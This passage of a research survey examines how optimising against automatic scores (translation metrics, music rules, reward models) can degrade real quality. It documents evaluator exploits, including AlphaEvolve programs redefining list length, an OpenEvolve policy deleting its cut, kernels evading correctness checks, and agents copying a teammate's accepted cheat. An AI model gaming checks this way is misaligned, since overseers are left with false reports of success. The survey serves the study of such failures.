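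Near-copies are harder to catch than noise because they are as fluent as their originals. A listener who doesn't know the corpus may rate one highly, and it will pass a fluency test. Adding such a test to remove noise makes near-copies more likely to win because they face less competition. Forbidding exact copies achieves little, as AddCarbon shows. The designer has to decide how different a new work must be, and the search may then produce works that are only just different enough.

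Templates are the hardest to judge because they have some of the intended quality. Musical equivalents would be a piece made entirely of cadences, or a "blues" that repeats one blue note. A listener who knows what the piece is meant to be will hear the resemblance, just as the "starfish" becomes plausible once a viewer knows its label. A designer can test for this type by playing the music to listeners and asking what it is before telling them.

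The encoding partly indicates which type of bad output to expect. A search that mutates separate pixels or notes from a random start is liable to produce noise. One that builds candidates from formulas or loops can easily produce templates. A program that can draw on stored works, as Spector and Alpern's could draw on Parker's melodies, can easily produce near-copies from the first generation.

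## Experiments that track quality as the score rises

A single bad output with a high score doesn't show whether the search improved the output at first, or when it began to make the output worse. Several researchers have therefore let one score guide the search, measured quality separately at several points, and looked for where quality stops rising with the score.

The second measurement has to be a held-out check, since a search can exploit anything it optimises. The measured outputs can be snapshots from one run or the results of separate runs of increasing strength. Separate runs are harder to interpret, because they may also differ by luck or in their settings. The starting point matters too, because a final output may be much worse than an earlier one and still be better than what the designer had before the search.

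### Translations evolved for a metric

In the most detailed evolutionary case, *Breeding Machine Translations*, Jon and Bojar (2023) evolved English translations of 150 Czech sentences. For each sentence, a translation model supplied 40 candidates, and 50 copies of each made up a population of 2,000. Each parent was the best of three candidates drawn at random. Crossover combined two translations, and mutation replaced, added or deleted words. Over 300 generations, the search produced up to 600,000 candidates per sentence.

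The fitness function was an automatic translation score, such as chrF (shared runs of characters), BLEU (shared runs of words) or the neural score COMET. Four other scores were not used in the search. Of these, Jon and Bojar trusted UniTE most, because it agrees well with human judgement and was built by a different team from COMET's.

In the first set of experiments, the fitness function compared each candidate with a human translation of the sentence. The table orders the results by search strength. Each pair of columns gives the score that guided the search and the UniTE score of the winning candidates.

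| How the winner was found | chrF | UniTE | BLEU | UniTE | COMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own first choice | 56.6 | 0.300 | 30.1 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| Best of the 40 candidates | 65.4 | 0.382 | 43.2 | 0.324 | 0.715 | 0.477 |
| Evolution by crossover alone | 71.4 | 0.202 | 50.8 | 0.170 | 0.772 | 0.514 |
| Mutation with words from the candidates | 84.9 | −0.062 | 68.9 | 0.064 | 0.887 | 0.582 |
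| Mutation with dictionary words as well | 87.1 | −0.078 | 69.5 | 0.063 | 0.897 | 0.588 |

Picking the best of 40 candidates by chrF, BLEU or COMET improved the translations. With stronger search, UniTE and the other three held-out scores fell well below their starting values when the search optimized chrF or BLEU, but UniTE kept rising when it optimized COMET.

An exact copy of the human translation would get the maximum chrF of 100 and would be a good translation, so the output that maximizes the score doesn't explain the fall in quality. The search reached 87 by collecting the right characters without making a good sentence of them. Even when the highest-scoring output is good, a search can therefore pass through bad outputs as the score rises. An analysis of the highest-scoring output alone would miss this.

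The second set of experiments used no human translation, since a designer who already has a good translation doesn't need a search. BLEU compared each candidate with the original 40, and evolution changed little because the most typical of the 40 was already close to the best answer. A version of COMET that uses only the Czech sentence and the candidate did far worse. When mutations could draw on a list of all English words, the search raised this score from 0.244 to 0.551, while UniTE fell from 0.300 to −0.326. One correct translation, "Model was killed by chef", became "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier".

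The sum of BLEU and the two versions of COMET gave the best result. Evolution under this sum raised UniTE for 62 per cent of sentences and lowered it for 35 per cent, compared with the model's first choice. Compared with the best of the 40, it raised UniTE for 43 per cent and lowered it for 35 per cent, so most of the benefit came from picking the best of the 40, a much weaker search than evolution. Jon and Bojar plotted UniTE generation by generation for two sentences under this combined score. In one, UniTE ended lower although the fitness had risen, and in the other both rose.

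They also searched for translations that gained on one score and lost on UniTE. They found such translations for 142 of the 150 sentences using the version of COMET that works without a human translation, for 113 using BLEU and for 57 using ordinary COMET. These counts include trivial losses, since any UniTE drop of at least 0.001 qualified.

The sample is small because the most expensive fitness function took five days to process 150 sentences, and several rows of results come from a single run. Nobody rated the translations systematically. Jon and Bojar also warn that the held-out scores resemble the fitness scores in design and training data, so they probably share some weaknesses. A fall in a held-out score is therefore more trustworthy than a rise. A drop in UniTE while chrF climbs is a clear divergence between the two metrics, but a rise in both UniTE and COMET may come from a mistake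 that both score highly.

### Melodies rated by listeners and a fading scream

Wiafe (2020) ran a genetic algorithm nine times to compose melodies for a University of Ghana thesis, *Composition and Evaluation of Music Using Artificial Intelligence*. Three runs stopped at 10,000 generations, three at 20,000 and three at 60,000. With 100 melodies per generation, even the shortest runs scored a million melodies. The fitness function added five rule-based scores, for chords, chord progression, fit to the key, voice leading and smoothness.

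Twelve graduate students rated one melody from each run on a scale from 1 to 9. The melodies from the shortest runs averaged 3.8, those from the middle runs 4.7 and those from the longest 6.1. All three melodies from the longest runs had higher totals than all three from the middle runs, which had higher totals than all three from the shortest. If the nine totals were in random order, this would happen once in 1,680 times.

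This may not show that more search gives better music, because the score had stopped rising long before most of the runs ended. It levelled off near 10,350 in every run, after anything from 750 to 11,000 generations, so the longest runs ended with no higher scores than the shortest. Once the best melodies have equal scores, selection does not favour the better-sounding ones, and it is hard to see how 50,000 further generations would improve them.

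The order of listening is a more likely explanation. The students received the files labelled from 1 to 9, with the shortest runs first, and Wiafe points out that they probably played them in that order. Their ratings may have risen as the style became familiar. Two students rated the last three files 9, 8 and 7, in that order, and two others gave all nine files the same mark. The study shows that listeners can give very different ratings to melodies with nearly equal scores, but it doesn't show that quality rises or falls with the score.

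*Generative Art Using Neural Visual Grammars and Dual Encoders* (Fernando, Eslami and colleagues, 2021) describes a clearer divergence between score and quality within a single run. The system evolves a picture to fit a title, which takes the place of a corpus. The picture's fitness is its embedding similarity to the title. At each step, the program compares two candidates and replaces the worse one with a mutated copy of the better one. A full run makes 100,000 such comparisons.

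For the title "scream", the population soon converged on one picture, and later mutations made only small changes. At first the picture looked more and more like a scream. Then the score kept rising while the picture became more abstract and, to a human observer, less like its title. Fernando and colleagues suggest that this was "some form of pathological overfitting". From then on, they randomly warped each picture before scoring it, so that a candidate could not depend on an exact arrangement of marks.

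This is the closest thing in evolutionary art to the curve of quality against score that a designer would want, but the evidence is thin. It is a row of pictures from one run, which the researchers judged themselves without publishing ratings. Someone who liked abstract art might prefer the late pictures. The same system produced many pictures that its makers found recognisable, including apples and tigers, so the "scream" run does not show what usually happens.

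### Summaries and Sudokus

The remaining studies in this section have better measurements, but none used evolutionary search. Most used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a text generator to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Others used best-of-*n*, which draws *n* outputs from a generator and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-*n* resembles a single generation of evolutionary search with no offspring.

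Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, first trained a network to imitate human summaries of news articles. They then continued training it with ROUGE-L, the overlap score that accounts for word order, as the reward. At each step, the network produced one summary by sampling and another by taking its most probable words. If the sampled summary had the higher ROUGE-L, training made its words more probable. A third network learned from a mixture of the imitation objective and the ROUGE-L reward.

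Five people rated each network's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which network had produced which.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |

As ROUGE rises down the table, readability rises slightly and then falls sharply. The rise is small enough to be chance, and Paulus and colleagues give no margin of error, but the fall of more than two and a half points is harder to attribute to chance. The typical fault was a string of short, broken sentences near the end. One summary of a motor-racing story ended in isolated words such as "In" and "And", yet its ROUGE-1 was 50.0, against 41.6 for the imitation network's summary of the same story. Relevance fell less than readability, as one would expect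 from a word-overlap score.

Reinforcement learning does not always ruin summaries. The system in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) used it to select sentences from the article, then rewrote them. Three people compared each of 100 of its summaries with an earlier system's and rated the new ones better for both relevance and readability. Training that only affects which sentences are selected is unlikely to produce fragments like the ones above. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because it was with a different system rather than the same system before reinforcement learning.

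Because readers' ratings are noisy, *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) also used a task with an exact test of quality. A generator received the first part of a Sudoku grid and had to fill in the rest, and a critic network estimated whether the finished grid was valid. The critic had learned from a million grids, including 500 invalid ones, all ending in 7, that the researchers had deliberately labelled as valid.

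The critic was right on 99.3 per cent of grids held back from training, but it accepted every one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7. During reinforcement learning, the average reward climbed above 0.8 out of 1, and the share of the generator's grids ending in 7 rose to about 85 per cent. The share of valid grids stayed below 15 per cent throughout. A generator trained only to imitate the positive examples, including the mislabelled ones, produced valid grids 74.7 per cent of the time.

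Here quality made no useful gain before it fell, so stopping early would not have helped. The critic's test accuracy was no guide either, because the test set contained very few grids of the kind the generator learned to produce. Pang and colleagues found a similar pattern in translation with a critic trained on experts' error marks. The critic gave an ellipsis a nearly perfect score, and more than three-quarters of the translations eventually contained one.

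### A formula for the rise and fall

Measuring a whole curve with human judges takes many ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this by replacing people with a large "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters. The gold model compared pairs of answers to written instructions, and they used its choices on up to 90,000 pairs to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a small reward model and measured quality with the gold model.

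They measured how far optimisation had moved the generator from its starting point by the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers. For best-of-*n*, the divergence follows directly from the number of candidates:

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

It is 5.9 for 1,000 candidates and 10.0 for 60,000, using natural logarithms. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$ as the distance, two formulas fitted the gold score, which is set to zero at the start:

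$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly the critic's errors pull it down later. Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives the distance at which quality peaks:

$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

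With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-*n* peaks at a distance of 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates, and the gain in quality is 1.25. With 60,000 candidates, the gain is still 1.16. Losing all of it would take about 200 billion candidates, because the distance grows so slowly with *n*, so best-of-*n* can go well past its peak with little noticeable harm. Reinforcement learning isn't slowed in this way, because each step starts from where the last one ended. Evolutionary search also builds on its own results, so in this respect it seems closer to reinforcement learning.

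Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates. They then tested it with 60,000, and its prediction held up. Larger critics gave higher peak quality and smaller values of β. More training data also helped, although critics trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

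The simple model with independent, normally distributed errors predicts that quality keeps rising, so something else must cause the fall in the curve. Gao and colleagues suspect that the critics fail on answers unlike those in their training data. But they measure quality with another network, the gold model, so the curves leave out any error that comes from differences between its scores and human judgments.

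The data in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) support a rise and fall in quality but don't show which formula is right. The paper examined training methods that learn from preferences without a separate critic, and used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in *d*, the form of the best-of-*n* formula, fitted about equally well.

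How the peak depends on the amount of preference data remained unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a formula. Suppose that the qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A critic has learned from *M* comparisons, and a share *p* of all answers is relevant to the current prompt. If *K* is the permitted KL divergence, the expected gain in quality is at most

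$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The second term comes from the number of answers compared. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and the data contain no information about any others, so an optimiser can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those. The best of many normal draws exceeds the average by an amount that grows very slowly with the number of draws. The ceiling is therefore about 3.9σ with 1,000 relevant comparisons and only 5.4σ with a million.

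The formula also suggests that searching further helps only until *K* reaches about log(*pM*). For best-of-*n*, *K* is about log *n* − 1, so the number of candidates worth drawing is roughly proportional to the number of relevant comparisons. By this estimate, picking the best of 16,000 melodies would require roughly 6,000 comparisons by listeners, though the constant is imprecise and real melodies are not independent draws.

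Aouad and colleagues tested the idea with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, critics of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each critic, they found the highest gold score that best-of-*n* reached with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest critic, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in *M*. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the preference labels.

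For the smallest critic, plain log *M* fitted almost equally well, at 99.0 per cent, so the data are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with suitable comparisons and a suitable critic, the gain can grow at the same rate as the ceiling. Their theory explains why further search stops helping, but not why it would do harm. The experiments located each peak using the gold score, which a designer with only the critic does not have.

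### When overlap with a reference helped

The strongest contrary evidence concerns BLEU, one of the two scores that went wrong in the translation experiments. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU to train language models to follow instructions, rewarding each answer for its overlap with a reference answer to the same instruction.

The first check compared BLEU with human preferences on 889 prompts for which users had chosen between two answers. BLEU with five reference answers matched the users' choice 74.2 per cent of the time, compared with 76.7 per cent for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1 per cent for always picking the longer answer.

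They then trained three models by reinforcement learning, making one pass through 5,000 prompts and sampling eight answers to each. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, where another language model judged the answers.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitation of the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
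| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

Training with BLEU as the reward improved every model. The results were close to those from the reward model, and slightly better for Llama. A random reward, a control that the music studies lacked, did little for the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one, so the gains came from BLEU and not from the training procedure alone. Performance on creative tasks did not suffer either. The larger Qwen model scored 66.7 on them with BLEU, 67.2 with the reward model and 60.4 with imitation.

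Chang and colleagues also looked for signs of hacking. The larger Qwen model began 27.1 per cent of its answers with "Certainly!", but fewer than 1 per cent of the references contained the word, so overlap with the references could hardly have rewarded it. The researchers suspect that training amplified a habit the model already had. The version trained with the reward model had a similar habit of opening with "Sure!".

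Two people then compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which training had produced each answer. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5 per cent of pairs, the other in 52.5 per cent. Both figures count ties in that model's favour, and the two raters agreed only moderately. Both were co-authors of the study, although they had not set up the comparison or seen any answers beforehand. Even so, they would have noticed answers as broken as the racing summary. On this evidence, optimising overlap with a reference can improve text by people's standards as well as by the score.

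### What separates the cases

The quality of the references is part of the explanation. In *BLEUBERI*, a single reference from a strong language model gave more than 72 per cent agreement with users, while references from a very small one gave 60.9 per cent, which is worse than picking the longer answer. References much longer than the answers also lowered agreement, probably because unmatched words outweighed the useful matches. But good references are not enough, since Paulus and colleagues rewarded overlap with human-written summaries, and Jon and Bojar used human translations.

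A reference answer also differs from a corpus because it responds to the same instruction as the candidate, so it contains facts and a format that a good response should share. A folk tune in a corpus isn't a correct answer to a task, and a new tune has no particular reason to share its notes. BLEU's success with references is therefore weaker evidence about evolved music than the resemblance between the scores suggests.

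How far the search moves from its starting point matters because a fluent generator rules out much of the nonsense. Chang and colleagues started with modern language models, and one pass of training probably left their fluency largely intact. In the translation experiments, mutation could put any permitted word anywhere, and only the fitness function could keep the text grammatical. The evolved pictures show the same effect. Of the encodings Fernando and colleagues tried, mutating individual pixels gave the worst results, producing pictures that scored high but looked nothing like their titles.

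But staying close to the starting point doesn't guarantee quality. The Sudoku generator failed even with a penalty for moving away, though Pang and colleagues had set that penalty to maximise the reward. Distance is also hard to compare between methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further than best-of-*n*, measured by KL divergence, for the same gain, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare different optimisers. Distance is also awkward to define for an evolutionary search, because a population doesn't come with a probability for each possible tune.

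The length of the search best explains whether quality rises with the score, at least for BLEU. Picking the best of 40 candidates per sentence by BLEU raised the held-out score, while evolution with up to 600,000 candidates lowered it far below its starting value. Chang and colleagues ran a comparatively light search, sampling eight answers per prompt, or 40,000 in all. Evolution can also fit each translation to its own reference, whereas a trained model benefits only from habits that raise the score across many prompts. Such a habit can still be a hack, like ending every Sudoku with a 7, so training one model for all prompts gives only partial protection.

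A longer run gives selection more opportunity to exploit the score only while the score can still rise. The melodies in Ghana went through millions of evaluations, but most came after the score had levelled off.

If this account is right, training for BLEU should eventually make answers worse too. Chang and colleagues say they did not fully explore training time, and their results come from the end of a single pass, so they don't show whether quality was still rising or had already peaked. Training for ten more passes and having people rate answers from each pass, in random order, would answer this for their models.

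## Reports of evolved programs that exploit their evaluators

A scoring program reads a melody, picture or translation as data, but it usually has to run candidates that are themselves programs, and a running program can delete files or use up memory. The search can then find evaluator exploits, which use a fault in the scoring program, as well as outputs that exploit what the score measures. Most of the evidence comes from people who were trying to evolve something useful and discovered that the high scores were misleading.

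### The deleted target files

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who had run evolutionary searches. One covers three incidents in automated program repair, where a system such as GenProg evolves a faulty program until it passes a set of tests.

In one incident, the fitness function rewarded candidates for how closely their output matched text files containing the correct output. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect fitness, although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the target files when it ran, and the test function, as written, then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others. This would happen, for example, if the function started its count of differences at zero and skipped any file it could not open.

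In the second incident, researchers tested GenProg on a faulty sorting program by checking whether the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. In the third, a limit on processor time led to programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses almost none. Neither result depended on a bug in the checks, which worked as written. The empty list resembles the melody of eight Cs, which satisfies every rule it is scored on. Of the three incidents, only the file deletion is clearly an evaluator exploit.

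Lehman and colleagues add that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to working repairs in all three cases.

The 2018 collection cites *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010) for the deleted files. That paper explains that the tests ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that protects the real one, because a mutated program might do anything, but it does not mention deleted files. The account is probably still reliable, because all three researchers are also co-authors of the 2018 collection.

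### Mutations written by a language model

Schulte and colleagues' mutations only copied, deleted or swapped instructions already in the program. In newer systems such as AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, a language model writes the changes. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve cannot modify. The model proposes an edit to an earlier program, the evaluation function scores the result, and the process repeats, often for days.

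OpenEvolve is an open-source system of the same kind. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* that it gives its language model the full parent program and three to five others chosen for high scores or for being unusual. The model can compare successful programs and imitate whatever they have in common, including an exploit, whereas mutation in the basic genetic algorithms for melodies did not depend on the score.

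Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, interviewed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months, and analysed their messages and the system's logs. One mathematician reported that AlphaEvolve "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length."

Suppose that an evaluation function checks every point in a list and, if all are valid, awards the length of the list as the score. In Python, the language in which AlphaEvolve evolves programs, measuring an object's length runs code that belongs to the object. A candidate program could therefore define its own kind of list, which holds ten valid points but reports a length of 1,000. The evaluation function would check the ten points and record a score of 1,000. Protecting the evaluation function from edits does not prevent this exploit, because the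 exploit leaves the function unchanged.

A search that only rearranges existing instructions would be unlikely to find this trick. The score rises only once the program has the new class, its false length and the line that uses it, so selection cannot build the trick gradually. A language model can write all three in one edit because it was trained on a lot of code that defines new classes.

Bäuerle and colleagues likewise say that mutations written by language models can make exploits "particularly ingenious". They did not compare AlphaEvolve with a system using simpler mutations, so this is their explanation of what they saw, not a measured difference. They also mention programs that returned an unexpected data type to get a high score.

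Bäuerle and colleagues call such exploits a frequent failure and say they remained common even after another AI agent had screened each experiment's design for known loopholes. One mathematician said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." Bäuerle and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem. The mathematicians using the system also found new results and published several papers, so the exploits slowed the work but did not make the system useless.

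### A policy that discarded nothing

When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores data about every token (a word or part of a word) in a cache, which can take up as much memory as the model itself. An eviction policy saves memory by determining which tokens to discard from the cache. Poudel and colleagues used OpenEvolve to search for better policies. Each policy's fitness was the model's accuracy on RULER after the policy had discarded tokens. RULER is a benchmark that tests how well a model finds and uses information in long prompts.

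In one set of four runs, two produced policies that scored 95.6 on a test that required them to discard 88 per cent of the cache. The model scores 95.7 with the whole cache. Poudel and colleagues thought the scores were suspiciously close, so they checked which tokens the policies kept and found that they had discarded none.

The starting program ranked the tokens, moved the best *k* to the end of a list and cut off everything before them. In both runs, the language model had removed the five characters of code that made the cut, so the policy returned the whole list. The evaluator never checked how many tokens were on it.

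| Run | Reported score | Score with the cut restored |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 95.6 | 68.2 |
| Fourth | 95.6 | 27.0 |

The best hand-designed policies scored about 70 in the same test. One run had therefore evolved a ranking nearly as good as the best existing ones and the other a very poor one, but the exploit gave both runs the same score. Once a policy keeps everything, its ranking no longer affects its fitness, so selection does not favor good rankings.

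Older mutation operators could also have found this exploit, since it only involved deleting a short piece of code, which they commonly do. Language models make more exploits reachable, but a missing check is dangerous with any kind of mutation.

### Speed-ups that shrank

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that evolves CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that for 186 of 250 tasks the system had found a kernel at least as fast as the standard version in PyTorch, a widely used software library. The reported median speed-up among those 186 was 1.52 times, and some operations had speed-ups of more than 50 times. The system checked each kernel by comparing its output with PyTorch's, and the company released more than 17,000 kernels as "verified".

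Within days, outsiders failed to reproduce some of the speed-ups. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined the kernels noticed the problem. The company then acknowledged, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that some kernels had escaped the correctness check through a memory exploit. This made it easy for them to be fast, because they no longer had to be correct.

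The company's researchers then examined the benchmark itself. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13. After they excluded nearly 90 tasks as flawed, the average fell to 1.49. The two averages cover different sets of tasks and come from a new run, so the drop does not measure how much the memory exploit had inflated the original results.

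Two of the excluded kernels show how varied the flaws were. One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal. The PyTorch code multiplied all the zeros, while the evolved kernel skipped them and ran 51 times faster. In the other task, the last steps apply a softmax to a single value. A softmax turns scores into shares that add up to 1, so a single share is always 1 and the long calculation before it has no effect on the result. The evolved kernel wrote the constant result directly and ran 124 times faster.

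Lange and colleagues count both kernels among the "fake" speed-ups, but both give the right answer. The first is a real improvement on wasteful code. The second exploits a badly designed task, and a flawless evaluator would still give it a high score. The memory exploit differs from both because it let incorrect kernels pass. Both kernels raise the average speed-up. Across 200 tasks, a single speed-up of 124 adds about 0.6 to the average.

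The original kernels are still in circulation. Before comparing its results with Sakana's archive, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviewed the archive's fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 problems. If that kernel gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, the paper moved on to the next fastest.

### How one exploit takes over

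An exploit needs to appear only once. In de Freitas and Guimarães' music system, copies of one measure could fill the population by chance, but selection spreads an exploit much faster. Many searches choose parents by tournament: the program draws *k* candidates at random, and the best of them becomes a parent. An exploit with the top score wins every tournament it enters. If $p_t$ is the share of the population that carries it in generation *t*, and all its offspring inherit it, then on average

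$$1 - p_{t+1} = (1 - p_t)^k$$

because a parent lacks the exploit only if all *k* candidates in its tournament lack it.

Schulte and colleagues used a population of 40, tournaments of three and at most 10 generations. With those settings, one exploit grows to about 3 copies after one generation, then 8, 20 and 35, and fills the population after five. It has roughly a 5 per cent chance of disappearing in the first generation because no tournament includes it.

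Mutation slows this down, because some offspring lose the exploit. If a share *s* of them keep it, the formula becomes

$$p_{t+1} = s\,[1 - (1 - p_t)^k]$$

With *k* = 3 and *s* = 0.5, the exploit levels off at 38 per cent of the population. It dies out only if at most one in three offspring inherits it. Even at 38 per cent, the run's top-scoring program is an exploit, so a designer who looks only at that program gets nothing useful.

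The size of an exploit's inflated score makes no difference in a tournament, but it does under roulette-wheel selection, where the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to the score. If 39 candidates score 50 each and an exploit scores 100, the exploit supplies about 5 per cent of the parents in a single generation. If it scores 5,000, it supplies 72 per cent. Capping the score therefore slows a takeover under roulette-wheel selection but not in a tournament.

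Poudel and colleagues recorded a real case in a longer run of 1,500 iterations, which took about three weeks. By iteration 1073, the search had found a genuine policy that scored 90.7. At iteration 1264, a program from a different line of descent scored 95.6 and became the new best. It was missing the same five characters as before, this time from code marked as off limits in the starting program. OpenEvolve did not enforce that restriction. The search did not retain the genuine policy, although OpenEvolve divides its population into separate groups and keeps the best program of each kind. Poudel and colleagues report the genuine policy as the result of the run, but they could do so only because they had a record of it and knew what to look for.

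When a language model writes the mutations, an exploit can also spread through the examples in the prompt. The AI CUDA Engineer shows its models up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness check, sorted from slowest to fastest, so they can infer what makes a kernel fast. A kernel that had evaded the check would come last, as the best example. When the system starts a new task, it also retrieves kernels from related tasks, which could carry an exploit over. Lange and colleagues do not report how often either happened.

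The program that deleted the target files gave every candidate a perfect score, including those not descended from it. After that, selection could no longer favor working repairs over broken ones.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 94 per cent of AI agents cheated on a programming task after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. The agents were fixed models sharing their work, and the study involved no evolutionary search.

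### What the reports leave out

Lehman and colleagues gathered their anecdotes by posting a call on the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions, chose 32 for a "greatest hits" collection and made the contributors co-authors. The collection also includes pleasant surprises, such as evolved tables that stand up and simulated creatures that gallop, so neither number is a count of failures.

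*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a sequel that covers machine learning more broadly. It presents 26 accounts that represent the work of more than 100 researchers. In 16 of them, scientists describe their own experience for the first time. The other ten come from public sources such as interviews and papers, and in some cases Dharna and colleagues asked the scientists for further details. Some of the 26 describe successes, such as a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo. Dharna and colleagues mostly left out staged tests, in which researchers set up a situation to see whether a model will misbehave. They invite readers to add more accounts to an open repository.

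Firsthand accounts are good evidence that something happened and how it worked. Collecting only accidental cases also avoids the objection that researchers went looking for bad outputs, which applies to the experiments with fooling pictures and hub texts. But both collections are biased towards cases that are surprising and easy to describe. Lehman and colleagues say that misjudged fitness functions are probably the most common source of surprise in their field, and that papers tend to report the final successful experiment as if it were the only one. The 2010 paper on program repair reports its work this way.

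This section includes only exploits that someone noticed. Researchers investigated them because the results were implausible: sudden perfect scores in the repair experiments, a near tie with the uncompressed model, and kernels that appeared up to 100 times faster. An exploit that made a kernel appear 5 per cent faster would have looked like ordinary progress. The reported cases are therefore probably more extreme than typical ones, and their number is a poor guide to how many exploits occur.

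Estimating a rate also requires knowing how many searches could have gone wrong. Bäuerle and colleagues report more than 2,300 experiments, many of them revised versions of earlier ones, but not how many were hacked. Two of Poudel and colleagues' four runs were hacked, but all four had the same starting program and the same missing check, so the result shows how easily a search can find that particular hole.

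In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents that use the command line. Leading models could hack 323 of the tasks, or 16 per cent, when given only the task description. This measures how many evaluators a capable model can exploit, but does not measure how often an ordinary search would exploit them. Nobody appears to have made a similar count for evolutionary search.

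### What applies to corpus scores

Many music systems evolve lists of notes, which cannot delete the corpus or misreport their own length. The risk returns when the candidates are programs. Sulyok's programs ran on a simulated computer and could only output bytes, so they had little opportunity to exploit the evaluator. But if a language model wrote ordinary Python programs to compose music, and those programs could read the corpus folder, one of them could open a file and return the tune in it, which would get the best possible score for distance to the nearest work.

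Corpus scores can have a gap much like the missing budget check. An eviction policy should keep the model accurate while discarding most of the cache, but the score measured only accuracy, so a policy could do well by keeping everything. An evolved tune should resemble the corpus while being new, but a score that measures only similarity rewards copying. Designers can look for such gaps before a search by scoring a few trivial candidates, such as an empty output or an exact copy.

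Implausibly high scores are a useful warning in music too. Poudel and colleagues had a natural ceiling in the uncompressed model's score, and the scores of real works can play a similar role. In the three-note example, the trill scored far higher than melodies sampled from the model. A designer who saw a similar gap between the winner and real melodies would have good reason to listen to the winner carefully before accepting it.

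Repairing the evaluator helps less when the score measures similarity to a corpus. Once Poudel and colleagues made their evaluator count the tokens, a policy that kept everything became invalid. A designer can fix a coding error in a corpus score in the same way, but the trill and the shuffled tune score highly even when the code is correct. Nobody has a better formula for rescoring a tune, so there is also no equivalent of the corrected 68.2.

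Two anecdotes in Lehman and colleagues' collection involve scores that are more like corpus similarity than those used in the program repairs. In the first, Marc Schoenauer evolved maps of underground rock to explain the recorded echoes of controlled explosions, using a standard criterion based on how the waves align. The search found maps with very high scores, but an expert rejected them as chaotic piles of rock that nobody with any experience would accept. The criterion measured agreement with the echoes but did not account for what geologists know about how rock forms.

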